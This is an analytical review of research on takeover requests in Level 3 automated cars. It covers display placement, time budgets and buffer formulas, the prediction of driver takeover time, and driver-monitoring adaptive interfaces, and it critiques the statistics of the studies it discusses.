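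A quiet country road with a limit of 70 km/h is complex by the display experiment's definition but simple by the time experiment's. On that road, a car following both rules would give 8 seconds' warning and, for an event without a hazard, use the head-up display. Software can implement both rules, but it needs a separate definition of complexity for each.

Every takeover in the display experiment involved a hazard, and none in the timing experiment did. Any difference that seems to come from the hazard could equally come from the sound, the countdown or the longer drive by hand, which also differed between the experiments. Every hazard takeover had a 7-second budget, so no data support the advice to use shorter budgets for hazards. The advice is also odd, because if a car recognises a wreck 12 seconds ahead, delaying the alert by four seconds has no benefit.

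### Results that change direction

Several findings appear one way round in the results and the other way round in the discussion, from which the rules follow.

| Measure | Direction in the results | Direction in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at traffic signs | More in simple surroundings | More in complex surroundings |
| Glances at mirrors | More in simple surroundings (4.6% against 3.6%) | Fewer in simple surroundings |
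| Spread of gaze across the scene | Wider in complex surroundings (1.77 against 1.70) | Wider in simple surroundings |
| Variation in speed | Greater in complex surroundings | Greater in simple surroundings |
| Drivers who looked at the road longer | Gaze group 1 | Gaze group 2 |

The results section is probably right, because it gives averages and test statistics. The reversals matter most for the 12-second rule. Gomaa and colleagues argue that drivers in complex surroundings need more time because they looked at more signs, but their results show that these drivers looked at fewer. Glances at signs and mirrors are no evidence for the rule if more glances would mean that drivers need time to take everything in and fewer would mean that they are overloaded. None of the gaze measures changed with the time budget, so they can't show that a longer warning helps drivers look around.

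The gaze groups come from the display experiment. Gomaa and colleagues summarised each driver's gaze in 20 numbers, such as the average length of a look at the road, and used an algorithm to sort the 29 drivers into two groups with similar habits. The grouping had a silhouette score of 0.22. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people resemble their own group much more than the other one. A common rule of thumb requires a score above 0.25 for even weak grouping, so the groups are closer to two halves of a continuous range than to two types of driver.

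Group 1 spent more time looking at the road and less looking at the task than group 2. These drivers missed 4 requests and responded about equally fast to both displays (2748 and 2750 milliseconds). Group 2, who were more absorbed in the task, missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the head-down display. Counting the misses, they responded 1062 milliseconds sooner to the head-up display.

The discussion swaps the groups, and the advice to use the head-up display for a driver who is watching the road seems to come from the swapped version. With the labels in the right order, the head-up display helped the drivers who were looking down at their task and made no difference to the response times of the others. A car would do well to use it for both. (In a separate analysis, the head-up display made steering calmer only for drivers who were less engaged in their task, so the evidence on attention is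 mixed in any case.)

Gomaa and colleagues also suggest switching to the head-up display when driving quality deteriorates. The car can't measure the driver's driving quality before the takeover, because it is still driving itself, and once the driver is steering badly, they have already responded to the takeover request.

### Were there 232 independent takeovers?

Eight takeovers by one driver provide less information than eight takeovers by eight drivers, because a slow driver tends to be slow every time. The statistical tests in the display experiment appear to ignore this. A test's degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information it assumes, and the tests comparing displays have 230, which is the 232 takeovers minus 2. A test that took account of the 29 drivers would have about 28. In the time experiment, the tests have 36 degrees of freedom for 37 drivers,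 so the team seems to have handled the repeated takeovers correctly.

Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives a simple example of this error. Ten rats, split into two groups, each do a coordination test on three days. The p-value is 0.045 if the 30 scores are treated as independent, but 0.069, above the usual 0.05 threshold, if the ten rats are treated as the independent units. Lazic notes that the error can make p-values too high or too low, so it matters which comparison it affects.

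The comparison between gaze groups is the most exposed, because each driver belongs to only one group. Gomaa and colleagues report a difference in reaction time between the groups with p = 0.04. Suppose that 30 percent of the variation in takeover times lies between drivers, which Lazic treats as a modest amount. With eight takeovers per driver, the group averages are then less certain than the test assumed, by a factor in the variance of

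1 + (8 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.1

The test statistic falls from 4.1 to about 1.3, and the p-value rises to about 0.26.

The comparison between displays is more reliable. Each driver used both, so a generally slow driver slows both averages, and ignoring this pairing may even have made the test too cautious. But a few people may account for most of the effect. Twelve of the 15 missed head-down requests came from the 15 drivers in group 2, and if four or five of them produced nearly all the misses, a new sample of 29 drivers could give a much smaller gap. A count of misses for each driver would show whether they did.

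### What the experiments can support

Gomaa and colleagues list several limitations. Crashing in a simulator has no consequences. The participants knew that a request would come, and some could roughly predict when, so drivers on real roads may respond more slowly. The team did not test rain, snow or fog. The scenarios may also have influenced the comparison of the two displays, so the team recommends repeating it with a separate group for each display and identical hazards for both.

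That concession weakens the case for a head-up default but doesn't remove it. The difference in misses is large, drivers also steered better with the head-up display, and no result in the experiment reliably favours the head-down display. A silent icon is better placed straight ahead of the driver than on a tablet beside the wheel.

The case against a 4-second budget is also good, though it depends partly on other experiments. Drivers given 4 seconds had an average of 1.3 seconds left when they pressed the button, far short of the 4-second buffer that Li, Wang and colleagues found necessary. With 8 seconds, the average driver in the time experiment had 4.6 seconds left, which is barely enough before allowing for slower drivers or the delay between pressing the button and steering.

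Gomaa and colleagues did not build or test an adaptive interface. In the 2023 plan, Engel proposed training a neural network to predict a driver's reaction time from their gaze and the display in use, and hypothesised that an interface based on it would get faster responses than a fixed baseline. The data in the 2025 paper allow a rough forecast for one rule. In the city, drivers would have responded more slowly and missed at least five more of 58 requests if the car had switched to the head-down display for hazards than if it had always used the head-up display.

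| Rule | Supporting result | Contrary result or gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-up display as the default | 3 misses against 15, better steering | No sound in the requests, scenarios not matched between displays | Stands for silent requests, compared with a tablet beside the wheel |
| Head-up when there is no hazard | Better steering when avoiding hazards | No takeover without a hazard | Untested, and no reason to limit it to such events |
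| Head-down for hazards in simple surroundings | None | 752 ms slower, at least 8 of the 11 misses | Contradicted |
| Head-up when the driver watches the road | None once the gaze groups are in the right order | The clear gain was for drivers absorbed in the task | Unsupported |
| 12 seconds in complex surroundings | Drivers rated the busy city as more demanding | No significant interaction, no effect of budget on speed or steering | Unsupported as an adaptive rule |
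| 8 seconds, not 12, in simple surroundings | None | No measure got worse at 12 seconds | Unsupported |
| More than 4 seconds everywhere | 1.3 seconds left on average, more time pressure than with 12 seconds | No hazards, no measured effect on driving | Stands, with support from other experiments |
| Shorter budgets for hazards | None | Every hazard came with 7 seconds' warning | Untested |
| Ignore the task when setting the budget | No significant effect of task on time left | Every driver had a task, and one of the two kept their eyes on the road screen | Undecided |

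## Calculating a time budget for each takeover

Gomaa and colleagues' rules sort the surroundings into complex or simple and then pick one of two time budgets. A car could instead estimate how long its driver will take to respond this time and add a margin. The Delft team of Liang, Calvert and van Lint proposes doing this with a short formula:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

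In this formula, designers choose the buffer in advance, whereas experimenters calculate it afterwards. In their review, Liang and colleagues consider this difference important because a buffer chosen in advance can also make up for a prediction that is too short.

### What the car needs to know before the request

The car needs estimates of how soon it will reach the boundary and how long the driver will take to respond, as well as a buffer suited to the manoeuvre. Suppose it is travelling at 100 km/h and its map shows a closed lane 600 metres ahead, which is 21.6 seconds away. If the driver's predicted response time is 2.5 seconds and the designers have set a buffer of 6 seconds, the car makes the request when 8.5 seconds, or 236 metres, remain. Until then it has to keep updating the predicted response time, since the driver may pick up a phone.

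Liang and colleagues divide the buffer into two parts. The safety buffer runs from the driver's first deliberate input to the end of the avoiding manoeuvre, and the comfort buffer is the time left after that before the boundary. If a driver with a 7-second budget starts to steer after 2.5 seconds and finishes changing lanes after 5 seconds, the safety buffer is 2.5 seconds and the comfort buffer is 2 seconds.

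Earlier formulas left out the comfort buffer. In *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, Tanshi and Söffker (2022) define the budget as takeover time plus the time the driver needs for the manoeuvre. They tested eight scenarios with 70 drivers aged 19 to 41. If the driver's hands were free, a 7-second budget suited speeds of 80 to 130 km/h with up to two other road users and three junctions. It was too long for simpler situations.

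*A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* describes a formula that uses the driver's own response time, their driving experience and the demands of the scenario. The experiment compared a 7-second time budget with budgets of 6, 5 and 4 seconds, with and without images to help the driver. The images made takeovers slower, so the paper recommends adding the time they require to the budget. The same should apply to a takeover request that gives a reason or recommends a lane.

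### The search for the right buffer

Liang and colleagues used their simulator experiment to choose a buffer. Each of the 57 drivers, aged 18 to 72, took over once for every combination of three traffic densities and three versions of the memory task, always with 7 seconds' warning. After each takeover, drivers rated how satisfied they were with their performance and how worried they had been about an accident. They also moved a slider between −10 and +10 seconds to show how much less or more time they would have liked.

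Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made all six of the team's measures worse. Drivers felt more pressed for time, less satisfied and more worried, came closer to a collision, and braked and steered harder. Harder memory tasks also lowered satisfaction, raised worry and reduced the minimum time to collision, but had no reliable effect on how much time drivers wanted (p = 0.168) or on how hard they braked or steered.

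Liang and colleagues then compared takeovers by buffer size. Satisfaction rose steeply between 0 and 1 second and was highest at 5 to 6 seconds, where worry almost disappeared. Minimum time to collision and the largest steering angle did not differ reliably between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 seconds, but peak braking kept falling as the buffer grew. The team concluded that outcomes level off at 5 to 6 seconds.

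With a 7-second budget, however, a 6-second buffer means the driver responded within 1 second, and hardly anyone is faster than that. The curve therefore levels off where the data end, so the experiment can't show whether 8 seconds would have been better. Even drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds asked, on average, for more time.

Neither traffic nor the memory task reliably changed how long the manoeuvre took once the driver had started it, so a constant safety buffer is reasonable for a single lane change. A driver who has to cross two lanes or stop would need a different value. A longer comfort buffer was associated with gentler braking, but it had no reliable link with satisfaction, worry or the wish for more time, so there is little evidence that this part of the buffer makes drivers feel comfortable.

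### From preferences to a rule

Adding the slider answer to the 7 seconds that drivers had gives their preferred time budget. Liang and colleagues grouped the takeovers by takeover time, took the median of each group and fitted a straight line:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Drivers who responded in 1 second wanted a time budget of 7 seconds, the same as they had been given. For each additional second they took to respond, drivers wanted another 0.86 seconds, which would make up for most of the delay.

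The team turned these preferences into a simpler rule with two fixed buffers. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for drivers who took over in 1 to 2 seconds, and 5.30 seconds for those who took 3 to 7. The rule adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

| Predicted takeover time (s) | Budget, two-buffer rule (s) | Distance (m) | Budget, straight line (s) | Distance (m) |
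|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.85 | 218 | 7.43 | 206 |
| 2.5 | 8.85 | 246 | 8.29 | 230 |
| 3.0 | 9.35 | 260 | 8.72 | 242 |
| 3.1 | 8.40 | 233 | 8.81 | 245 |
| 4.0 | 9.30 | 258 | 9.58 | 266 |
| 6.0 | 11.30 | 314 | 11.30 | 314 |

When the prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.1 seconds, the budget drops by almost a second, or 26 metres, so a slightly slower driver gets less time. The budget doesn't recover until the prediction reaches 4.05 seconds. With the straight line, slower drivers always get more time, and the buffer shrinks slightly, from 5.7 seconds for a 3-second prediction to 5.3 seconds for a 6-second one.

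The drop falls in the middle of the usual range of takeover times. In the Munich traffic experiment, drivers took 2.57 seconds on average with empty neighbouring lanes and 3.42 seconds with 10 vehicles per kilometre. With those averages as predictions, the two-buffer rule gives a time budget of 8.92 seconds with empty lanes and 8.72 seconds in traffic, so drivers would get less warning in traffic, where they need more. The straight line gives 8.35 and 9.08 seconds.

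Liang's thesis puts the cut-off at 3 seconds in the chapter on the experiment but at 2 seconds in the conclusion. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds gets 8.85 seconds under one version and 7.80 under the other, a difference of 29 metres of travel. The drop has no benefit at either cut-off, so the straight line is the better rule.

In Liang and colleagues' results for a 7-second budget, the drivers who responded within about 2 seconds, leaving buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, were the most satisfied, the least worried and the gentlest on the brakes. This is evidence against the reason Liang and colleagues suggest for giving quick drivers a larger buffer, which is that people who take over within 3 seconds are often hasty and overreact.

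### Is the rule better than a fixed budget?

The team checked the two-buffer rule against the preferences that drivers had given with the slider. Its budgets were closer to these preferences than a fixed 7 seconds, with a mean absolute error 13 percent lower. (The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, whichever direction it goes in.)

A fixed 7-second budget is a weak baseline because drivers generally wanted more time, so any longer budget, even a fixed one, would have come closer to their answers. At a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, the average in the Delft review, the straight line gives 8.4 seconds. Comparing the rule with a fixed budget of 8.4 seconds would show how much of the 13 percent comes from adapting and how much from giving everyone more time. The team also seems to have checked the rule on the same drivers whose preferences supplied the two buffers, using their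 measured takeover times instead of predicted ones. Both choices would give the rule an advantage it wouldn't have in a car, which would need to predict takeover times for new drivers.

None of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget, which Liang and colleagues list among the study's limitations. The slider answers are guesses about what a longer warning would have been like, and people who have just squeezed past a crash may well ask for more time than they would use.

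A longer budget may also do little to offset the effects of dense traffic. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which denser traffic led to more abrupt braking and acceleration and a less stable path, whether drivers had 7 or 10 seconds' warning.

### One budget can't separate the buffer from the driver

Every time budget in the Delft experiment was 7 seconds, so the buffer was always 7 seconds minus the takeover time. For example, a driver who took 2 seconds always had a 5-second buffer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a longer buffer from the effect of a faster takeover.

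Quick takeovers probably also come more often from drivers who were already watching the road, were more skilled or had an empty lane beside them. Each of these would make the manoeuvre smoother whatever the buffer. Traffic is the clearest case, since it slowed drivers in Munich and worsened every outcome in Delft. If traffic caused both the short buffers and the hard braking, giving drivers in traffic a longer buffer might change very little.

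The calculated buffer may also differ from the time drivers actually had. Some takeovers in the Delft data had buffers of about a second and still ended without a crash. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second, which is hardly enough distance to steer around the wreck. The car had probably slowed down before the driver's first counted input, so the driver would have had more time than the formula assumes.

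To separate the buffer's effect from differences between drivers, experimenters would have to vary the time budget independently. Each driver could face the same crash with 7, 9 and 11 seconds' warning in random order. If the drivers who took 4 seconds to respond did better with the longer budgets, the extra time would have to be the cause. The experiment would also produce buffers well above 6 seconds and could show whether outcomes level off.

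### A buffer chosen from crash risk

Two papers from 2021, both summarised by Liang and colleagues, approach the problem by studying crashes. In one, Li, Hou and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no event, to relate crashes among visually distracted drivers to the time left when the driver took over. Crashes were less likely when more time was left.

Designers can run such a model backwards to get a buffer from an acceptable crash risk. If *p* is the probability of a crash, the model has the form

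ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × buffer

so the buffer for a chosen risk is

buffer = (*a* − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))) / *b*

With the invented values *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.65, the required buffer is 3.0 seconds if the designer accepts a crash in 5 percent of takeovers, 4.0 seconds for 1 percent, and 5.4 seconds for 0.1 percent. Whether a buffer is sufficient therefore depends on how much crash risk the designer accepts, which experiments cannot determine.

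Li, Wang and colleagues at Delft studied passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do. They tested four buffers from 3 to 6 seconds and chose 4, but they give different reasons for that choice in two papers. According to their review, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that met a collision rate set in advance. According to their paper on the simulator experiment, every takeover succeeded with all four buffers, and drivers liked 4 seconds best. Both accounts could be true if the collision rate came from a model instead of from counted crashes.

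If drivers did prefer a 4-second buffer, they wanted much less time than the 5.30 to 6.35 seconds in Delft. Li, Wang and colleagues' drivers had tried the buffers they were judging, which makes their answers more credible than slider positions. The choice of buffer greatly affects the sensors a car needs. For a driver expected to respond in 2.5 seconds, a 4-second buffer gives a budget of 6.5 seconds, or 181 metres at 100 km/h, compared with 246 metres under the Delft rule.

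### How well can a car predict takeover time?

The formula needs one driver's takeover time in one situation, but published models mostly predict group averages or broad ranges, which are easier to predict. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* pooled data from earlier experiments and predicted the average takeover time of a group of drivers with a mean absolute error of about 0.5 seconds. DeepTake classified 93 percent of takeovers correctly, but only as under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds, or over 7 seconds. For a driver in the middle class, the formula gives a budget anywhere from 8.3 to 12.3 seconds.

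*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* fitted regression models to 753 takeovers, and these models also predicted takeover times accurately in other experiments. But the driver's age and task, which an adaptive interface would ideally use, did little to improve the predictions.

Liang tried to predict individual takeovers in the Delft experiment, using 479 of the 513 after removing early responses, missed button presses and incomplete questionnaires. One model used 13 characteristics of each driver, such as age, annual mileage and trust in the automation. Another used only the driver's spare capacity, the difference between how capable the driver felt and how demanding the takeover felt. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), Liang, Kästle and colleagues added measures of situation awareness,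 meaning how well the driver understood the scene, and also predicted the button press that switched off the automation.

| What the model predicted | What it used | Mean absolute error (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 13 driver characteristics | 1.00 |
| Takeover time | Spare capacity | 0.94 |
| Takeover time | Both | 0.94 |
| Takeover time | Driver characteristics, situation awareness and spare capacity | 0.88 |
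| Button press | Driver characteristics | 0.50 |
| Button press | Driver characteristics and situation awareness | 0.45 |

The time of the button press is about twice as easy to predict, but it only marks when the driver was ready to press the button. A time budget based on it would start the buffer before the driver had decided what to do.

The 13 characteristics explained about 1 percent of the variation in takeover time, and adding spare capacity raised this to 14 percent. A car could not reach 14 percent with the same measures, because drivers reported their spare capacity after each takeover. One of the statements they rated, "I responded to the takeover request promptly", is close to a report of the takeover time itself. The thesis also describes a random split of the takeovers into training and test data, so the same driver could appear in both. Takeover times would probably be harder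 to predict for new drivers.

The thesis also reports a straight line from spare capacity to takeover time that explains much more of the variation, 96 percent, but only between group averages, where the differences between individuals have cancelled out. The straight line for preferred budgets has the same weakness, because the 95 percent it explains is variation between group medians. It is a reasonable guide to the budget a typical driver with a given takeover time wants, but a poor guide to any particular driver's preference.

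Another difficulty is that the time budget affects the takeover time the car is trying to predict. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' 2013 experiment took an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget, about 0.4 seconds more for each extra second of budget. Suppose a car predicts 2.89 seconds from such data and applies the Delft rule, which gives a budget of 9.24 seconds. At the same rate, the driver would take about 3.8 seconds, leaving a buffer of 5.5 seconds instead of 6.35. Wu and colleagues' results for budgets of 7 to 11 seconds suggest a much smaller delay, about 0.3 seconds in this example instead of 0.9. A predictor for an adaptive interface needs training data from the range of budgets the interface will use.

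### What a one-second error does

A prediction that is a second too short takes a second off the buffer. If the car predicts 2.5 seconds and the driver takes 3.5, the Delft rule leaves a buffer of 5.35 seconds instead of 6.35. The same error would cut a 4-second buffer to 3 seconds, less than the minimum that the review reports. A prediction that is a second too long should only give the driver an extra second.

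Liang's design favours longer predictions, because underestimating the takeover time can leave the driver too little time to avoid a crash, while overestimating it mainly reduces comfort and efficiency. The two-buffer rule undermines this precaution, because a longer prediction can shorten the time budget. If a driver needs 2.9 seconds and the car predicts 3.1, the budget falls from 9.25 to 8.40 seconds.

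The size of the errors also shows how much a car could gain from adapting. Suppose designers want 95 percent of drivers to keep a buffer of at least 4 seconds, and that prediction errors follow a bell curve. Take the thesis's model that used both driver characteristics and spare capacity and had a mean absolute error of 0.94 seconds. Its root mean square error, a measure that gives large misses more weight, was 1.21 seconds. Designers would have to add a margin of

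1.645 × 1.21 ≈ 2.0 seconds

for a total buffer of 6.0 seconds. A car that ignored the driver and always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.31 seconds, judging by the variation the model left unexplained, and would need 6.2 seconds. The prediction shortens the warning by less than 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres at 100 km/h. The model that also used situation awareness had an error of 1.12 seconds and would shorten it by about 0.3 seconds.

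These takeovers all involved the same crash and the same kind of task, with drivers who expected a request within a minute. Drivers on the road would vary more, from those watching the traffic to those half asleep, so a good predictor would have more differences to detect. But the bell curve underestimates how long the slowest drivers take. A model that explains 14 percent of the variation predicts close to the average for nearly everyone. For a driver who takes 7 seconds, the Delft rule leaves 2.35 seconds if the model predicted 3.0, and 1.4 seconds if it predicted 3.1.

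### When the sensors set the limit

A car can't request a takeover until it has detected the problem, so the driver's actual time budget is the shorter of the calculated budget and the detection distance divided by the speed. With a detection distance of 200 metres, a car travelling at 100 km/h can give the driver at most 7.2 seconds. The Delft rule sets a longer budget for anyone who takes more than 0.85 seconds to respond, so practically every driver would get the same 7.2 seconds and the prediction would make no difference.

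Slowing down can make up the shortfall. To give its driver 8.85 seconds, the car in this example can brake gently, at about 1.2 m/s², from the moment of the request. It would then reach the obstacle at 63 km/h if the driver did nothing. From 130 km/h, the same 8.85 seconds would require braking at about 3 m/s², which is firm enough to affect the cars behind.

Liang limits the formula to boundaries that the car knows about well in advance, such as the end of the approved stretch of motorway, roadworks or severe weather. She argues that the car needs an automatic fallback for sudden hazards. The evidence doesn't match this rule, because the safety buffers come from drivers steering around a crash that the car detected 7 seconds away. A driver who takes over at the end of an approved stretch may have nothing to steer around and may need a much shorter buffer.

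When the car knows about a boundary a minute ahead, it can give an early notice and then a request 15 seconds before the boundary, which is more time than the Delft rule would give anyone who responds within 9 seconds. Predicting the takeover time adds little in this case. It also adds little for a fallen load 150 metres ahead, since the car should make the request at once. The formula would matter most for problems the car detects roughly 8 to 12 seconds ahead, when it could wait another second or two and the driver might benefit, for example by finishing a sentence.

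## Sensing the driver and switching the interface

In Delft, a driver's age and yearly mileage were poor predictors of takeover time. The driver's activity when the request comes may predict it better, because a driver has to put down a phone or turn back from the rear seat before steering. An adaptive interface would detect that activity and change the request to suit it. It has to judge the activity correctly often enough to work better than a good warning that is the same for every driver.

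### The loop and its weak points

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a closed lane 12 seconds ahead while its driver plays a game on a phone. A camera films the driver's face, and software detects that the head has been down for some time. The software then estimates the driver's state, ideally as a length of time. MEDIATOR, an EU-funded project on sharing control between drivers and automation, used a "time to driver fitness", which Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2021) defines as the time until the driver can drive safely again. The car uses this estimate to choose when to make the takeover request, where to show it and what form it takes. It then uses its sensors to check whether the driver is responding. If not, the car makes the request more insistent and finally stops.

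Errors can enter at every step. *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) used a production camera system and a running count to estimate distraction. The count rose while the driver's face pointed more than 10 degrees away from the road ahead, and fell ten times as fast once the driver faced the road again. If the camera lost the face, the software assumed the driver was looking away, which is the safer mistake. A three-second glance at the road therefore cancelled 30 seconds of looking away, though few drivers can take in a busy motorway in that time.

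Delay is another problem. In MEDIATOR's test car, the software that decided on warnings ran only once a second, and a warning could come several seconds after the distraction that caused it. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) reports that this delay made the warnings hard to understand. A driver who hears "distraction detected" after looking back at the road learns very little from it and may start to ignore the voice warnings.

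The car also has to decide how long to wait for the driver to respond. With a 7-second time budget at 100 km/h, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² must start braking within 4.7 seconds of the request if it is to stop before the obstacle. By the lognormal estimate, about 15 percent of Körber and colleagues' younger drivers in dense traffic would not have steered or braked by then, so the car would brake hard for them even though many were about to act. Slowing gently from the moment of the request lets the car wait longer and makes the eventual stop less violent.

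A takeover request is easier to escalate when the boundary is far away. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which people could sleep while the car drove. The takeover request raised the reclined backrest, showed a message and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds, then continuously for the last 5, and the car stopped if nobody took over. A car at 100 km/h travels 833 metres in 30 seconds, so this procedure suits a motorway exit but is useless for a fallen load on the road.

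### Which driver states matter

The evidence is clearest for objects in the driver's hands. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) pooled Level 3 experiments published up to January 2020. Having to put something away lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, and a visual task lengthened it by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. If takeover times varied as much as in Körber's group, which had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds, these effects would be about 0.7 and 0.4 seconds. The analysis covered only takeover time, so it doesn't show whether the slower drivers also drove worse.

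*The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, reviews several of the individual comparisons. The times below are measured to different end points, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Awkward task | Time (s) | Easier task | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marberger, real road | Reaching into a bag on the back seat | 5.1 | Tasks without turning round | 3 to 3.6 |
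| Marberger, real road | Reading a printed magazine | 5.0 | Tetris on a mounted screen | 3.5 |
| Zeeb, lane change | Reading on a hand-held tablet | 2.8 | Reading on a mounted tablet | 2.25 |
| Zeeb, braking | Reading on a hand-held tablet | 3.1 | Reading on a mounted tablet | 2.9 |
| Wandtner, hands on wheel | Texting on a hand-held tablet | 1.78 | Texting on a mounted tablet | 1.33 |

Holding a device delays steering more than braking, probably because a driver can brake with a phone still in one hand. The differences also seem larger when there is no hurry. A phone holder or an in-car screen would remove much of this delay for everyone, without any sensing. Shi and Bengler suggest this, as well as a place to drop a book quickly.

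The evidence on mental load is mixed. Jarosch and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers on a phone call braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do, perhaps because the conversation kept them alert. In other experiments, a demanding memory task impaired takeovers about as much as a visual task did. A car that warned earlier whenever it detected a high mental load would therefore help some drivers and needlessly interrupt others.

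Fatigue develops over minutes, so the car has longer to detect it, but changing the alert won't cure it. Fiorentino and colleagues found that alert messages somewhat reduced fatigue from having too little to do, but not fatigue from lack of sleep. For a sleepy driver, the useful adaptations are to plan the handover much earlier, suggest a break, or not hand over at all if the car can stop somewhere safe.

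Gaze is the easiest driver state to measure but also the one most easily misread. In Gaspar and colleagues' simulator, drivers who got a reminder to look up after 30 seconds spent 35 percent of the time facing the road, compared with 15 percent without reminders. When the screens suddenly went blank, the reminded drivers placed 80 percent of the surrounding traffic correctly, compared with 73 percent for the others (p = 0.057), a small improvement given that their time facing the road had more than doubled. Research on inattentional blindness shows that a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and head direction doesn't establish where the eyes are pointing.

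### What the car can measure about its driver

Ordinary driving offers many clues that a driver is tired or distracted, such as drifting in the lane or jerky steering. These clues disappear when the car steers itself, so Gaspar and colleagues expected cameras to work best in automated cars.

| Signal | What it shows while the car drives itself | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and pedal sensors | Whether the driver is touching the controls | Almost nothing about a driver with hands off | In ordinary cars, most useful after the request |
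| Face camera | Head direction, gaze, closed eyes | Looking is not the same as understanding | In production cars |
| Heart rate | Slow changes such as growing sleepiness | Needs a chest band or hands on a sensor | Research cars |
| Brain recording | Mental workload, in principle | Needs a headset, and movement disturbs it | Laboratory |

The rules for Level 3 cars require some driver monitoring, so an adaptive interface can often use a camera that is already installed. But the camera has to work for every driver. Fiorentino and colleagues excluded people who wore glasses or were taller than 1.90 metres from their Swedish road test, because either could interfere with the eye tracking.

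In the same test, software estimated sleepiness every five minutes from heart rate variability, measured with a chest band. Heart rate variability is the small changes in the time between heartbeats. Drivers also rated their own sleepiness, and an experimenter in the back seat triggered the fatigue warnings by hand. So the road test shows how people reacted to the warnings, but not whether the car could have issued them automatically. Brain recordings are probably least reliable at the takeover, when the driver starts turning the wheel.

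Laboratory accuracy figures need some care. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (Wan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) predicted how quickly drivers would press a takeover button from their eye movements in the 5 seconds before the request. Its best model was 82 percent accurate on a random fifth of 108 takeovers. That probably means it got 18 of 22 right, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 61 to 93 percent. Because the team split the data by takeover, the model may also have trained on other takeovers by the drivers it was tested on.

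Only 27 of the 42 participants produced usable data, even with eye-tracking glasses in a simulator. The non-driving task (watching videos or reading news and messaging) also changed the eye measures without reliably changing the reaction time. A car that adapted to those measures might therefore respond to a difference that doesn't matter for the takeover.

Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026), in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, reviewed 85 studies and classed only 12 as dealing directly with Level 3 driving. Another 49 used tasks that stood in for the demands of driving. The studies reported different measures of success, so their detectors were hard to compare. The team calls for longer tests on real roads.

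### Adaptive interfaces that drivers have tried

Gaspar and colleagues' experiment is one of the fairer tests because it compared the adaptive interface with a reasonable fixed one. Twenty-four people, in three groups of eight, played a trivia game while the simulated car drove at 65 mph (105 km/h). One group got a loud beep and an icon 7 seconds before roadworks. Another got the same request, but if the camera system classed the driver as distracted, a "Look Forward" message and repeated dinging came three seconds before it. The extra message made no significant difference to when drivers put their hands on the wheel (p = 0.18) or began to steer (p = 0.92).

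With eight drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also could show little of the value of adapting, because everyone was playing the same absorbing game. When nearly every driver is distracted, an adaptive warning is almost the same as giving everyone a two-stage warning. Nobody hit the roadworks, so 7 seconds was enough for these takeovers.

The same drivers also faced sudden failures, in which the automation drifted on a bend and then switched off. The adaptive group got its extra message three seconds before the failure, but a real car could send this message only if it could predict the failure. Regular reminders to look up do not require such a prediction, and drivers who got them strayed less from the middle of the lane than drivers without them (p = 0.03). However, the reminders interrupt the reading and gaming that Level 3 is meant to allow.

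Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues (2022), in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, matched the form of an early notice to the driver's task. Drivers playing a phone game got a text message on the phone, those watching a film felt the seat vibrate, those reading a book heard a voice, and those in conversation saw a message on the windscreen. In the comparison session, every notice was spoken. The takeover request itself was the same tone in both sessions, played about 5 seconds before the hazard.

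With the adapted notices, the 19 drivers in the analysis pressed the takeover button sooner and kept closer to the middle of the lane. The effect on reaction time was large, but the statistical tests treat the drivers' 452 successful takeovers as nearly independent, so the result is less certain than it appears. The voice is a middling default because, although it works wherever the driver is looking, it competes with conversation and has no second signal to back it up. A voice combined with seat vibration would have been a stronger default for comparison.

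The notice came about 45 seconds before the hazard, or roughly a kilometre at the experiment's 80 km/h, so it would work only for planned handovers. Participants disagreed about the adapted notices. Seven liked the text message best, while five objected to it, partly because it could cover other urgent messages. Some found the seat vibration alarming, and others couldn't tell from it where to look. The experimenters assigned the tasks, so the results don't show how often a car would confuse a book with a tablet.

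Phones also let the car time a request to a break in the task, such as the end of a sentence or a turn in a game. Waiting makes sense only when there is time to spare. With the closed lane 12 seconds ahead and a calculated budget of about 9 seconds, the car can wait 3 seconds. If breaks come every 10 seconds, one will fall within that period about 30 percent of the time. Otherwise, the car will wait the full 3 seconds and interrupt anyway. A fair test would compare waiting for a break with sending the request at once, which leaves the driver free to finish the sentence.

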